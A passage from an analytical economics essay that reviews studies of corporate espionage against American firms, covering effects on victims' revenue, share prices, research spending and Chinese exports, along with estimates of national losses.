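Victims' revenue falls by about 40% within five years and is still down after eight. Research spending eventually falls by a similar amount, but more gradually, though these estimates are noisier. Kao and Tadepalli find no sign that victims were already falling behind in the four years before the theft.

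Within four years, total assets are about 30% lower and intangible assets, such as patents and brands, are about 60% lower. After five years, domestic sales and sales to China are each about 60% lower, so the damage extends beyond the Chinese market.

Profit margins show no clear change, which suggests that victims became smaller without earning less on each sale. This is slightly odd if a competitor is using stolen technology to undercut them, because victims would probably cut their prices in response. However, the margin estimates are noisy, so margins may have fallen moderately.

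The revenue loss is surprisingly large in dollars. Before the theft, successfully targeted firms had an average log revenue of 8.0, which is about $3 billion a year if the figures are in millions of dollars, as is usual in company databases. A 40% loss would be about $1.2 billion a year. Prosecutors usually put much lower values on the secrets themselves, and Searle and Vivian, who studied share prices, called the effect of such thefts "surprisingly small". A single secret can support a large part of a company's business, and a firm with one known theft may have suffered other, undiscovered ones. But attributing an average loss of this size to theft requires strong evidence.

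### Valspar and the failed thefts

The main evidence comes from failed attempts. The Department of Justice's *Former Paint Manufacturing Chemist Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets* (2010) describes how David Lee prepared to leave Valspar. He began negotiating with Nippon Paint in September 2008 and started downloading files in November. By March 2009 he had taken about 160 secret paint formulas, as well as cost data and product research. He resigned on 16 March and had a ticket to Shanghai for 27 March. The plea agreement valued the trade secrets at $7 million to $20 million.

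Lee still had a flash drive of Valspar data when the authorities arrested him that month, according to PCI Magazine's *Former Employee Pleads Guilty to Theft of Trade Secrets*. Nippon Paint was not a defendant. Coe (2010) reports in *Ex-Valspar Chemist Gets 15 Months For Secrets Theft* that prosecutors had asked for 57 months in prison. The judge sentenced Lee to 15 months and ordered him to pay nearly $31,000 towards Valspar's internal investigation.

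Employees may be more likely to look for a new job, and to take secrets with them, when they can see that their company is in trouble. If that were why victims' revenue fell, revenue should also fall at firms like Valspar, where the theft failed, because Lee was just as keen to leave and behaved much like a successful thief until his arrest.

Kao and Tadepalli find no clear decline at these firms. They then test whether the change after successful thefts differs from the change after failed ones. This test, called a triple difference, compares before with after, victims with competitors, and successful thefts with failed ones. The table gives their estimates in log points, averaged over all years from the start of the theft, with standard errors in brackets.

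| Outcome | After successful thefts | After failed thefts | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −0.276 (0.081) | −0.049 (0.116) | 0.003 |
| Research spending | −0.175 (0.109) | −0.003 (0.128) | 0.274 |
| Total assets | −0.158 (0.086) | −0.019 (0.122) | 0.182 |
| Intangible assets | −0.366 (0.164) | −0.042 (0.261) | 0.083 |

The average revenue loss after a successful theft is 24%. This is less than 40% because it includes the first few years, when the loss was still growing. The reported p-value means that a gap this large between successful and failed thefts would be very unlikely if both had the same effect on revenue.

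The difference in research spending could easily be due to chance. Kao and Tadepalli explain that research spending falls substantially only many years after the theft, so averaging over all years dilutes the effect. This explanation may be right, but the average fall of 16% after successful thefts isn't statistically significant at the 10% level either. The claim that espionage reduces research by about 40% therefore depends on the later years of the event study, which have the fewest cases.

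The revenue result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.003 suggests. If the two revenue estimates were independent, their standard errors would imply a p-value of about 0.11. The estimates share some comparison firms, so they could be correlated, which would make the difference between them more precise. But a p-value of 0.003 would require a correlation of about 0.76, and the research spending figures imply only about 0.1. Kao lists the study as a working paper, so a later version may explain the discrepancy.

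The placebo group, firms where the theft failed, is small. It makes up about a quarter of the cases at listed firms, which suggests fewer than 30 firms. The 95% confidence interval for their revenue runs from −0.28 to +0.18 log points and just reaches the estimate for successful thefts, so the placebo result alone can't rule out that failed thefts were followed by equally large losses.

The test would also mislead if the firms with poor security were going to decline anyway. Kao and Tadepalli reply that whether a theft succeeds often depends on luck, such as whether someone catches the employee in time. They also find no statistically significant differences between the two groups' accounts before the thefts, but with so few firms, a test can miss quite large differences. The typical successfully targeted firm had about 80% more revenue than the typical firm in the other group, and an average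 gross margin of 41% compared with 52%.

### Where the losses concentrate

Kao and Tadepalli split the cases by how much damage the victim claimed in court. Revenue fell only at firms in the half with the higher claims. They conclude that these firms lost technology that was especially important to their competitive position, while the other thefts did little harm. This resembles the East German results, in which a small share of the stolen items seems to have produced most of the benefit.

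However, the claims depend partly on the outcome, because victims make them after the theft, often years later. A firm whose sales have collapsed has more reason to claim large damages, even if the collapse had another cause.

The split also makes the size of the average loss harder to believe. If half of the victims lost nothing and the average loss was about 0.5 log points, the other half must have lost about 1.0 log points on average, or 63% of their expected revenue. A loss that large would be catastrophic for an industry leader. The calculation is rough because cases that never reached court have no damage claims.

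Revenue losses are also larger in industries that spend relatively little on research, although one might expect secrets to matter most in high-technology industries. Kao and Tadepalli's preferred explanation is that slow-moving industries have a few key technologies that stay valuable for a long time, while a design stolen in a fast-moving industry would soon have become obsolete anyway.

Kao and Tadepalli mention two other explanations. Firms in low-research industries may be less able to invent a way around the theft, or they may have thinner margins and so suffer more from any new competitor. Kao and Tadepalli do not choose between these, and probably can't with their data, because dividing the successful cases at listed firms in two leaves only about 40 firms in each half.

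After espionage, the victims' revenue falls in both concentrated and competitive industries, but their research spending falls only in competitive ones, where many firms share the market. Kao and Tadepalli think a dominant firm still earns enough after a theft to pay for its research, while a firm with many competitors has to cut its research budget.

### Could the victims have declined anyway?

Many of the victims were industry leaders. A firm may be the largest in its industry partly because of a few lucky years, and when those years end, its revenue will drop relative to its competitors' even if no one has stolen from it.

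To check this, Kao and Tadepalli follow firms from the quarter in which they first became leaders. They find no systematic decline afterwards, especially among firms that later became victims. The average leader among the victims had held its position for more than 15 quarters before the theft, so most were not just briefly lucky. But the check mainly covers the years before the thefts. It makes a sudden decline seem less likely, although it doesn't show what would have happened to these leaders without the theft.

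Leaders keep their position for about as long in targeted industries as in similar ones, and there is no statistically significant difference in how far ahead they are or how concentrated the industry is. So spies don't seem to have simply chosen industries where the leader was about to lose its position.

Comparing victims with their American competitors overstates the loss if the victims' customers moved to those competitors. Suppose a victim loses $10 million in sales and a similar competitor gains the same amount. The gap between them grows by $20 million, twice the actual loss. To test for this, Kao and Tadepalli use firms in neighbouring industries as the comparison group, and find no clear gain or loss among the victims' direct competitors.

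This is reassuring about the method but does not show where the lost customers went. Chinese companies are the obvious candidates, and many are unlisted, but Chinese exports do not show the expected gains.

Bad publicity can't explain the early part of the decline. In half the cases, the first public announcement came at least 2.2 years after the theft began, so customers had no news to react to until then.

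The choice of statistical method does not seem to matter much either. The standard event-study regression can give wrong estimates when thefts happen at different times, because it sometimes compares firms that suffer a theft later with firms that have already suffered one. Here most of the comparison firms never appear as victims, and five newer methods designed to avoid the problem give similar results.

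Selection by detection is harder to deal with. Failed thefts usually come to light because someone catches the thief, but a successful theft may come to light because the victim loses sales to a suspiciously similar product and investigates. If so, successful thefts that did no damage are more likely to remain undiscovered, and the known cases will overstate the average loss. A decline unrelated to theft could have the same effect, because a firm in trouble looks for reasons and may find a real but harmless theft that a thriving firm would have missed.

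The failed cases do not correct for this bias, because their discovery doesn't depend on what happened to revenue afterwards. The lack of a revenue decline before the theft doesn't rule the bias out either, since the losses that lead to an investigation would come after the theft began. It is hard to say how large the bias is. Some cases came to light in other ways, for example when security companies that weren't looking at the victim's sales found the hackers' tools.

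Undetected thefts at the comparison firms bias the estimate in the opposite direction. So do bankruptcies, because the worst outcomes then drop out of the later years' accounts. The evidence makes it likely that some thefts seriously damaged American companies, but the 40% is better read as an estimate for thefts serious enough to become known than as the expected cost of a theft.

### How the victims responded

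Kao and Tadepalli looked at whether firms became more careful about sharing their technology or doing business in China after thefts that benefited China. For this analysis, they measure time from the end of the theft, their best estimate of when the firm found out.

In the five to ten years after the espionage, victims were 20–30% less likely to apply for any patents in a given year. This seems to be because they did less research rather than because they became more secretive. Secrecy would have reduced the number of patents per dollar of research spending, which did not fall and may have risen. This ratio is an imperfect measure, because patents often come from research done several years earlier, so it rises for a while after a firm cuts its research budget even if nothing else changes. Victims were also no less likely to patent with inventors living in China, and Chinese firms cited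 their patents as often as before.

Kao and Tadepalli studied hiring using records of Optional Practical Training, a programme that lets foreign graduates of American universities work in the United States for up to three years. They counted Chinese workers with advanced degrees in science and engineering, whom a worried employer might see as the greatest risk. After the espionage, victim firms employed about as many of these workers relative to revenue as before. The estimates generally rule out a change of more than 0.02 standard deviations.

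The LinkedIn data are less clear. Employment fell by about 40% among both Asian and non-Asian staff. Among scientists, it fell by about 50% for Asians and 30% for non-Asians, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

Kao and Tadepalli think Asian scientists left more often because they had better job offers elsewhere. They base this on employees' online reviews, which did not become more negative about diversity and inclusion. This evidence is weak because they had to estimate most of the diversity and inclusion scores before 2020 from the text of the reviews. They also acknowledge that an employer could quietly stop making offers to Chinese scientists without existing staff noticing. The LinkedIn data also can't be used to distinguish Chinese employees from other Asian employees. The visa records are evidence against widespread discrimination in hiring recent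 graduates, but it is still unclear whether experienced scientists faced discrimination.

Victims did not leave China or reduce the number of countries where they did business. They also said very little about the thefts. Kao and Tadepalli used a language model to compare earnings calls, in which executives answer investors' questions, at firms where thefts succeeded and firms where they failed. Of 16,350 features of the text, only two changed differently between the groups, one related to formatting and the other to the word "while". The analysis covers only the first 16,000 characters of each transcript, so it probably misses many of the questions. But Kao and Tadepalli also read some of the calls themselves and found little discussion of espionage, even after it had become public.

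They combine patents per research dollar, Chinese inventors, Chinese citations, Chinese hires and geographic markets into an index of openness. Over the eight years after a theft ended, they can rule out a fall in the index of more than 0.04 standard deviations, so the individual results are unlikely to reflect only a lack of data.

They suggest several reasons. Executives may not want to alarm shareholders, and the managers closest to the stolen project may play down a failure that could hurt their careers. Some firms may be too confident that they can stay ahead. Others may have already known the risk and taken the precautions they thought worthwhile.

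Firms may also have responded in ways that these data do not show, such as restricting access to internal files. Kao and Tadepalli think this is unlikely to explain the result, because so much knowledge spreads through patents, collaboration and foreign business. But those channels mostly carry knowledge that a firm has chosen to share. Patents are public, so filing fewer of them would not have stopped Lee from copying Valspar's formulas, though an alert when a technical director downloads 160 formulas might have. A firm that introduced such alerts after a theft would appear in this study not to have responded.

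## Stock-price studies, patent studies and national loss estimates

Measuring a theft's effect on revenue takes years of accounts, but share prices react to news within days. If a theft will reduce a company's future profits, its shares should fall as soon as investors find out. Several economists have used these falls to estimate what stolen secrets were worth to their owners. The falls are tiny compared with the 40% loss of revenue that Kao and Tadepalli estimate.

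These studies measure abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's price change that the overall market's movement does not explain. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day prosecutors announce that someone stole its secrets, the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 1.4%. The expected return was a 0.6% rise, so the abnormal return is −2.0%. If the company was worth $10 billion, its shareholders lost about $200 million relative to the expected return. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly, and then average over many companies so that unrelated news mostly cancels out.

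### Share prices after trade-secret prosecutions

Searle and Vivian searched all 94 federal district courts for criminal trade-secret cases from 1996 to 2020, and matched 103 of them to companies listed at the time. Searle (2021), in the blog post *Do trade secrets matter*, called the market "remarkably nonplussed." Over the 11 days around the first public mention of a theft, the average abnormal return was between −0.15% and −0.04%, depending on how they calculated the expected return. The average was slightly positive over three days, and the worst estimate over 21 days was −0.49%. None of these averages is statistically significant.

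However, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall. The differences Searle and Vivian report between groups of cases imply that individual returns had a standard deviation of roughly 6.5 percentage points. With 103 cases, the average has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

Earlier studies found losses but covered very few cases. Carr and Gorman (2001) studied 11 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89% on the day of the announcement. Gupta (2016) studied a single dispute between the technology firms Lexar and Toshiba. Lexar's shares lost 3.1% but quickly recovered when the case ended in its favour.

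Michaelides and colleagues (2024), in *The value of trade secrets*, also found losses, using a larger sample of 72 incidents. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025) summarises their results. They analysed cases in which the announcement of court proceedings was the first public mention of the theft. When the thief had acted for a foreign government, the victim's shares lost 1.26% to 1.74% at first and 2.20% after a month. The average loss was $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion per incident, so the average victim must have been worth more than $100 billion. A few giant companies can dominate a dollar average, so the percentages are more informative.

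The foreign connection does not seem to explain why Michaelides and colleagues found a loss and Searle and Vivian did not. In Searle and Vivian's data, thefts for foreign beneficiaries had about the same effect as domestic ones. Differences in event dates may matter more. When Searle and Vivian compared their dates with Carr and Gorman's for 12 similar cases, three differed by at least 98 days. An 11-day window will miss the reaction if the date is wrong by that much. The two results are also closer than they look, since a fall of 1.26% is just within Searle and Vivian's margin of error.

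Research on cyberattacks gives another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found an average abnormal return of −0.89% for incidents between 2012 and 2022, which looked highly significant with conventional methods. But share prices swing more than usual around such news, and similar companies tend to move together, so the incidents are not fully independent observations. After correction for both problems, the average was no longer significant, although data breaches still stood out, with a loss of 1.3%. *HACKED*, by Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2024), used another large international sample and found a fall of 0.24% on the day after an attack, which reversed in about two weeks. The loss that Michaelides and colleagues found was still growing after a month, so the theft of secrets may do more lasting damage than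 an ordinary breach.

As in the revenue study, a few cases seem to account for most of the harm. Searle and Vivian gave a case one point for each of four signs of severity: a parallel civil lawsuit, a thief from outside the firm, a secret in the top third by value, and a company among the defendants. Cases with no points had an average abnormal return of about +1.5%, and those with three points lost 6% to 10%. Only seven cases had a corporate defendant, so the figures for the most severe thefts are very uncertain.

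### How can shares fall 2% if revenue falls 40%?

A lasting 40% loss of revenue should greatly reduce a company's value. Take a company with constant revenue and profit margins, whose investors discount future profits at 8% a year. If a theft reduces its revenue by another 8 percentage points each year until the loss reaches 40%, and the revenue never recovers, the company is worth about 34% less. Even if revenue recovers completely after ten years, it is worth about 16% less.

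One explanation is that the announcement often comes years after the theft began, when investors have already seen weaker sales in the company's accounts.

In one case, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel paid an employee of AMSC, an American wind-technology company, for source code. Sinovel accounted for three-quarters of AMSC's turnover and stopped accepting its shipments in April 2011, but the theft became public only in September. Searle and Vivian measure an abnormal return of −15% over the 11 days around the September news, which excludes any fall in the share price that spring. The damage from the stolen code is also hard to separate from the damage from losing the main customer.

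Investors may also hear of a case before its official date. Li, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage*, studied 137 trade-secret lawsuits and found abnormal returns around court decisions, consistent with information leaking beforehand.

Economists could test the late-news explanation by following share prices from the start of the theft instead of from the announcement. If the explanation is right, victims' shares should fall gradually relative to their competitors' shares. Share prices are noisy over several years, but with about 80 successful thefts, an average fall of 34% should be visible.

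Searle and Vivian suggest that investors may already have priced in the risk of theft, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. If every company has a 10% chance of suffering a theft that would cut its value by 34%, investors will pay 3.4% less for each of them. When one company turns out to be a victim, its shares should still fall by about 32%, because investors did not know which companies would be affected.

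The samples also differ. Searle and Vivian include domestic thefts and do not separate successful thefts from failed ones, which would dilute any effect. Researchers could test this by calculating abnormal returns for Kao and Tadepalli's successful cases. But the sample probably isn't the main reason, because in Searle and Vivian's study, even firms in the third of cases with the most valuable secrets lost only about 2.4%.

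The announcement can also contain good news, because it usually means that the authorities have caught the thief and may stop a competitor from using the secret. The change in share price shows only the combined effect of the theft and this good news.

Finally, the 40% may be too high. The secrets in Searle and Vivian's cases had a geometric mean value of $2.7 million, based on court documents and sentences. Losing that much would reduce the share price of a $10 billion company by less than 0.03%. The arithmetic mean was about $95 million, still less than 1% of the company's value. Courts may undervalue secrets, and investors may underestimate the consequences of losing them. Still, late news and an overstated revenue effect together seem the most likely explanation.

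The studies also differ on which companies suffer most. Searle and Vivian find larger share-price losses at firms that spend heavily on research, whereas Kao and Tadepalli find larger revenue losses in industries that spend little on it. This may be because investors worry most about innovative firms' future products, which do not yet bring in revenue, but both results are too weak to support much theorising.

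### Patents and scientific papers

Curti and colleagues (2024) studied how innovation at victim firms changed after 52 incidents of trade-secret theft. The Australian Institute of Criminology cites an earlier version, *Corporate espionage and innovation*, along with a European Commission report, for the claim that such theft can undermine innovation. Patent counts are an ambiguous measure of innovation. A victim may file fewer patents because it does less research or because it has become more secretive, and it may file more without doing more research because it no longer trusts its ability to keep secrets.

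In *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Lattanzio and Ma measured companies' exposure to cyber risk by counting security terms in their annual reports. More exposed companies spent about as much on research as others but relied more on patents. Their patents were simpler, and they earned lower returns on their research, possibly because patents show competitors what the companies are working on.

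By contrast, companies facing greater cyber threats seem to publish significantly fewer scientific papers, writes Tim Martens for Bocconi University, who studied the effect with Christelle Alkhoury, Xiaochi Ge and Christoph Sextroh. A single breach in an industry can be enough to reduce publishing. The researchers estimate that the lost knowledge costs society hundreds of thousands of dollars per breach, well below the average cost of the breach itself, which IBM put at $4.88 million in 2024.

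The two results are compatible. A company that fears theft has reason to patent more and publish fewer scientific papers, because a patent gives legal protection in return for disclosure and a paper does not.

They are harder to reconcile with Kao and Tadepalli, who found that espionage victims did not become more secretive. But their index of openness does not include scientific papers, so it would miss the change that Martens and his colleagues found. Kao and Tadepalli also compare victims with competitors in the same industry. If one theft frightens the whole industry into publishing less, the comparison won't show a difference. Their result is therefore good evidence that victims did not become more secretive than their competitors, but weaker evidence that espionage has no effect on openness.

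### When the fear of spying reduces research

Companies may also do less research because they expect someone to steal the results. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models this with two firms. Firm A can do research and develop products, while firm B can only develop products. Firm A must first make a breakthrough, which it cannot patent and which may turn out to be impossible. Either firm can then turn the breakthrough into a product if it knows about the discovery, and the first to finish gets the whole prize.

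At the start, B pays for a probability μ of infiltrating A. If it succeeds, it sees in real time everything A learns. A cannot detect the infiltration, but it knows how strong B's incentive to spy is and correctly estimates μ.

The easiest way to solve the model is to work backwards. If only A has the breakthrough, its expected profit is

V(alone) = (λ_A × π − c_A) / (r + λ_A)

where λ_A is the rate at which A finishes the product, c_A is its development cost per year and r is the interest rate. If B has the breakthrough too, B's speed λ_B is added to the denominator, which makes A's expected profit smaller:

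V(race) = (λ_A × π − c_A) / (r + λ_A + λ_B)

Since A doesn't know whether B has got in, it values a breakthrough at

V = μ × V(race) + (1 − μ) × V(alone)

While A searches for the breakthrough, every month without success makes it less confident that there is one to find. It stops when its confidence falls to

p = k / (η × V)

where k is the yearly cost of research and η is the yearly rate of success if the breakthrough is possible. At that point, the expected gain from more research only just covers the cost. More spying lowers V, so A gives up sooner. B in turn spies more if it expects A to search for longer, because A is then more likely to find something worth stealing. In equilibrium, each firm's choice is the best response to the other's.

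The main prediction is that a larger prize, for example from stronger patents, can reduce innovation. In the following example, A starts 50% confident, with λ_A = 0.4, λ_B = 0.5, r = 0.1, η = 0.5 and yearly costs of $10 million for both research and development.

| Prize | Chance of infiltration | Value of a breakthrough to A | A gives up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 20% | $90 million | 2.5 years |
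| $180 million | 20% | $112 million | 3.0 years |
| $180 million | 80% | $74 million | 2.0 years |

If B's spying stayed the same, the larger prize would make A search for six months longer. But the prize is also larger for B, and if B responds by raising its chance of infiltration to 80%, A gives up six months earlier than it did with the smaller prize. B will respond this strongly only if it can expand its spying cheaply, so Chen and colleagues show only that larger rewards can reduce innovation. More efficient research can also reduce it.

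The effect also depends on who does the spying. When an independent hacker steals the breakthrough and can sell it to only one of the firms, A does more research than when B spies directly, because A can pay the hacker to keep the secret from B.

Kao and Tadepalli's finding that victims eventually spend less on research fits the general idea but does not test the model. In the model, A does less research because it expects spying, whether or not B gets in. Competitors with the same fears would also cut back, so comparing victims with competitors would miss this. Lattanzio and Ma's finding that research spending is unrelated to cyber risk is some evidence against the model. But their measure covers all cyber risks, including the theft of customer data, which wouldn't give a company much reason to stop looking for a breakthrough.

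### How researchers arrive at national totals

Politicians often quote an estimate that trade-secret theft costs advanced economies 1% to 3% of GDP. It comes from a 2014 report by the consultancy PwC and CREATe, a non-profit that helps companies protect intellectual property. CREATe's president presented it to the US Senate (Passman 2014, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft*). The researchers had no usable data on stolen secrets, so they used the size of other activities they considered comparable.

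| Activity | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Fraud by employees, worldwide | 5% |
| Illicit money leaving 55 developing countries | 3.7% |
| Tax evasion, United States | 3.25% |
| Corruption, worldwide | 2.9% |
| Research and development, United States | 2.7% |
| Black markets, worldwide | 2.5% |
| Drug trafficking, United States | 1.4% |
| Software piracy, worldwide | 0.1% |

Only four of these eight figures are between 1% and 3%, although the report argues that most are, and one of the four is research spending, which is not a loss. More importantly, there is no reason to think that trade secret theft costs about as much as drug trafficking or corruption.

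In 2017, the US Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property nevertheless applied the 1% to American GDP and got $180 billion for 2015, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology. Using 3% would give $540 billion. Morrison Foerster's *Striking the Balance in Trade Secret and Corporate Espionage Disputes* quotes the commission's upper figure of $600 billion a year. The security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated only $10 billion to $12 billion a year for the United States, assuming that losses from stolen intellectual property resembled those from other cybercrime. Their figure covers only cyber theft, but a difference this large mainly shows how much these totals depend on the chosen comparison.

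The Australian Institute of Criminology's own estimate is more careful. Its researchers added up separate costs for the 2023–24 financial year and got a total of at least 12.5 billion Australian dollars. Australia's domestic intelligence agency, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, funded the work. The table uses the upper estimate for each published item.

| Cost | Million Australian dollars |
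|---|---|
| Cyber incidents at businesses and universities, excluding stolen intellectual property | 1,208 |
| Malicious insiders at businesses and universities | 350 |
| Intellectual property stolen from businesses | 1,901 |
| Intellectual property stolen from government, non-profits and universities | 628 |
| Protection, response and other costs without published figures | about 8,400 |

About two-thirds of the total consists of costs without published figures, mostly for protection and response. Stolen intellectual property accounts for only about a fifth, and that part relies on bold assumptions. An earlier study found that Australian businesses with intellectual property rights were 1.6 times as profitable as those without. The institute assumed that theft would reverse this advantage, although profitable businesses may be more likely to acquire such rights. It had no data on how often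 theft occurs in universities and government research, so it used the proportion of articles encountered by journal editors that are plagiarised, about 2.5%.

The institute calls its total an underestimate because it leaves out undetected spying and most long-term effects. The total is probably too low, but the figure for stolen intellectual property could be too high or too low.

None of these totals measures the thief's gain in productivity. Australia's spending on vetting staff and securing computers does not help a foreign factory produce anything. Lost profits also don't show whether the recipient could use what it stole. The institute describes a mining company that lost an estimated 1.43 billion Australian dollars in revenue after hackers stole information including its position in price negotiations. Its customers could then force down the price, but cheaper ore does not help a steelmaker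 get more steel out of each tonne. The thief's productivity gain could also be larger than the victim's loss, as in East Germany.

### Lost growth

Annual totals also miss the effect of companies no longer investing in ideas they cannot protect. *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft* (Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond, 2013), a study for the Brookings Institution, therefore treats theft as a cause of slower growth instead of a loss of assets. If theft reduces an economy's growth from 2.0% to 1.9% a year, output is about 0.1% lower after one year than it would otherwise have been, and about 3% lower after 30 years.

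Friedman and colleagues use case studies, interviews and published research to identify how losing different kinds of data harms different industries. Stolen emails may reveal a company's bid for a large contract, for example, while stolen designs may help a competitor make the same product. They then simulate how production and investment in innovation would shift between industries in the long run, depending on which data companies can protect. They find that a security measure that helps one industry may do nothing for another.

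This approach is better suited to estimating long-term damage than adding up one year's costs. But the results come from simulations, so they depend on the assumed harm to each industry and do not measure how much growth the United States has lost. The model also covers only the victims' economy. Estimating the gain to the country that receives the stolen information would require a similar model of its economy, including how much of the information its companies could use and how much of their own research they would give up.

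## Whether Chinese industries gained from the thefts

Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 of their 164 incidents to a listed recipient, so they look for China's gain in the exports of whole industries, using United Nations trade statistics. This can also capture benefits that spread beyond the first recipient, for example when an engineer changed jobs or a ministry passed a design to several firms.

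### Targeted products and their neighbours

Exports can reflect productivity because countries tend to export what they make relatively cheaply, which is the main idea of the Ricardian model of trade. If a stolen process lowers the cost of making pumps in China, China's pump exports should rise. Exports usually change by more than costs do. If a 1% cut in costs raises exports by 4%, a common assumption, a 40% rise in exports requires costs to fall by only about 8%. Changes in exports are therefore not directly comparable with the TFP estimates for East Germany.

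Kao and Tadepalli match each victim's main industry to narrow customs categories. They compare these with closely related categories that no known theft affected, such as a different type of pump. A category counts as targeted from the first known theft in its industry. The analysis covers only the 129 incidents attributed to China, of which 103 succeeded and 26 failed. In slightly simplified notation, the equation for country i's exports of product s in year t is

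log exports(i, s, t) = Σ [γ(k) + β(k) × US(i) + δ(k) × China(i)] × D(k, s, t) + α(i, s) + α(i, t) + ε

D(k, s, t) marks the years since the first theft, as in the revenue equation, and γ(k) is the change in exports for countries other than the United States and China. β(k) and δ(k) measure how much the American and Chinese changes differ from γ(k). The constants α(i, s) remove permanent differences in what each country exports, and α(i, t) remove anything that affects all of a country's exports in a given year, such as a stronger currency.

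In the March 2026 draft, American exports of targeted products are about 40% lower ten years after the theft, and world exports are about 10% lower. Chinese exports also fall at first but later recover. Kao and Tadepalli conclude that the thefts caused a net loss instead of simply moving sales from the United States to China.

This conclusion goes further than the method allows. The 10% seems to be an average for countries other than the United States and China, and the equation appears to give every country and product equal weight. A fall in Denmark's exports of a rare chemical would then count as much as a fall in Germany's exports of a common one. Total world trade in the targeted products could have grown even if the average exporter sold less.

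The American figure is also surprisingly large. Suppose the victims account for half of an industry's exports and lose 40% of their own, while their American competitors neither gain nor lose, as the company accounts suggest. The industry's exports then fall by only 20%. For the industry to lose 40%, the victims would have to lose 80%. Kao and Tadepalli reply that many victims sell several products and may lose more on the affected ones, that a few very large firms often dominate an industry, and that thieves target many industries repeatedly. These explanations are plausible, but American export controls could also have contributed, because most of the targeted industries make goods with military uses.

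### Why the estimate fell from 60% to 40%

In their December 2025 draft, Kao and Tadepalli estimated that American exports fell by 60%. *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated that figure in February. In March, Kao and Tadepalli cut their estimate of the fall by almost half in logarithms, from 0.92 to 0.51.

Neither draft explains the change. Both describe the same 129 incidents, the same matching of industries to products and the same comparison categories. The main difference is in D, which Kao and Tadepalli defined in December as 1 if a theft had happened "at or before" a given year, and in March as 1 only if exactly k years had passed. Under the December definition, several indicators equal 1 at once, so each coefficient measures only an additional step, and the total effect is the sum of the steps.

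This may have been only a slip in the text, but some other year-by-year estimates also changed. For example, the estimated fall in victims' intangible assets went from 20–30% within three years to 60% within four. The simple before-and-after averages for revenue and research stayed the same. This pattern would fit a correction to how Kao and Tadepalli coded the years, although their year-by-year employment estimates did not change. Whatever the reason, the size of the export loss depends on details of the analysis, so 40% is only a rough estimate.

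### Chinese exports also rose after failed thefts

As they had with company revenue, Kao and Tadepalli repeated the export analysis for failed thefts, which should have had no effect. Exports from the United States and other countries did not fall, which supports the view that successful thefts caused the losses. But Chinese exports rose even though these thefts had failed.

Something else was evidently raising Chinese exports of these products. Industrial policy is a likely candidate, as in East Germany, because a government that subsidises an industry may also want foreign technology for it.

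In their December draft, Kao and Tadepalli took this result as a sign that they might have overstated the effect on China. In their March draft, they instead argued that Chinese exports would have risen without the thefts, so the true effect was even more negative than it looked.

The disagreement is about what would have happened to Chinese exports anyway. Suppose that ten years after a successful theft, Chinese exports are back at their original level relative to the comparison products. The implied effect of the theft then depends entirely on the assumed trend without it:

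| Assumed change without the theft | Observed change | Implied effect of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | 0% | −17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −20% | 0% | +25% |

The first row corresponds to the March interpretation, which implies that China would have exported more if the police had caught the thieves in time. This would be odd but not impossible. Companies with stolen designs may have done less research of their own, as seems to have happened in East Germany. Foreign governments may also have restricted imports from industries with a reputation for theft.

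The last row is also possible, because spies may have tried hardest, and so succeeded most often, in industries where Chinese firms were struggling. Without the thefts, those firms might have fallen further behind. Industries where theft failed would then be a poor guide to how industries where it succeeded would have fared without it.

About a third of the product categories in the analysis of failed thefts (33.6%) also appear in the analysis of successful ones. This overlap makes the two groups more alike, so it can't explain why Chinese exports rose after failed thefts but showed no lasting rise after successful ones. Undetected thefts are a more serious concern. A thief who was caught may have had a colleague who wasn't, in which case part of the rise after "failed" thefts came from espionage. Chinese makers of the comparison products may also have benefited, since a stolen method for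 making one type of chip can help with others.

Because the baseline is so uncertain, the export data are compatible with a gain, a loss or no effect. They do show that Chinese exports did not boom after the typical successful theft.

### What export figures miss

Even with a perfect baseline, export data wouldn't show a gain that stayed inside China. Suppose China imports $10 billion worth of a component each year, $6 billion from the United States and $4 billion from other countries. Chinese companies then use a stolen process to make half of that supply at home. American exports fall by $3 billion and other countries' exports by $2 billion, while Chinese exports don't change. The trade statistics show only the fall in exports, although Chinese factories now produce an extra $5 billion worth of the component.

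This is roughly the pattern that Kao and Tadepalli found. In the March draft, they added the caveat that their method may understate China's gain because Chinese firms may replace imports. This possibility also undermines their argument that the fall in world exports shows a net loss, because moving production from a foreign factory to a Chinese one can reduce world exports without reducing world output.

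This explanation can be tested with UN trade data, which record where exports go. If Chinese firms were replacing imports, exports to China should account for most of the fall in American exports of the targeted products, and China should also have imported less of them from other countries. The company accounts give only mixed support, because the victims' sales fell about as much in the United States as in China, and import replacement in China cannot explain the fall in US sales.

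Most military gains also do not appear in export data. A stolen radar design may greatly improve a Chinese fighter even if China never sells the radar abroad, and the aircraft's improved performance has no market price. This omission is large because the thefts so often involve dual-use industries.

Falling prices can also hide a gain. If a stolen process lets Chinese firms sell 20% more units at a 25% lower price, the value of their exports falls by 10% even though the firms have become more productive.

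### Sinovel after the theft from AMSC

Individual cases avoid some of these problems because the recipient's own sales are on record. Sinovel, the turbine maker that stole AMSC's source code, was doing very well just before the theft, with 23.2% of the Chinese market for new turbines in 2010, according to *China's Sinovel replaces GE as world's second largest wind turbine maker* (2011). The Department of Justice dates the download of the source code to 7 March 2011. Interfax's *Sinovel suffers 73 pct plunge in 2011 net profit* (2012) reports that Sinovel's sales fell by almost half that year.

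| | 2010 | 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20.3 billion yuan | 10.4 billion yuan | −49% |
| Net profit | 2.86 billion yuan | 0.78 billion yuan | −73% |
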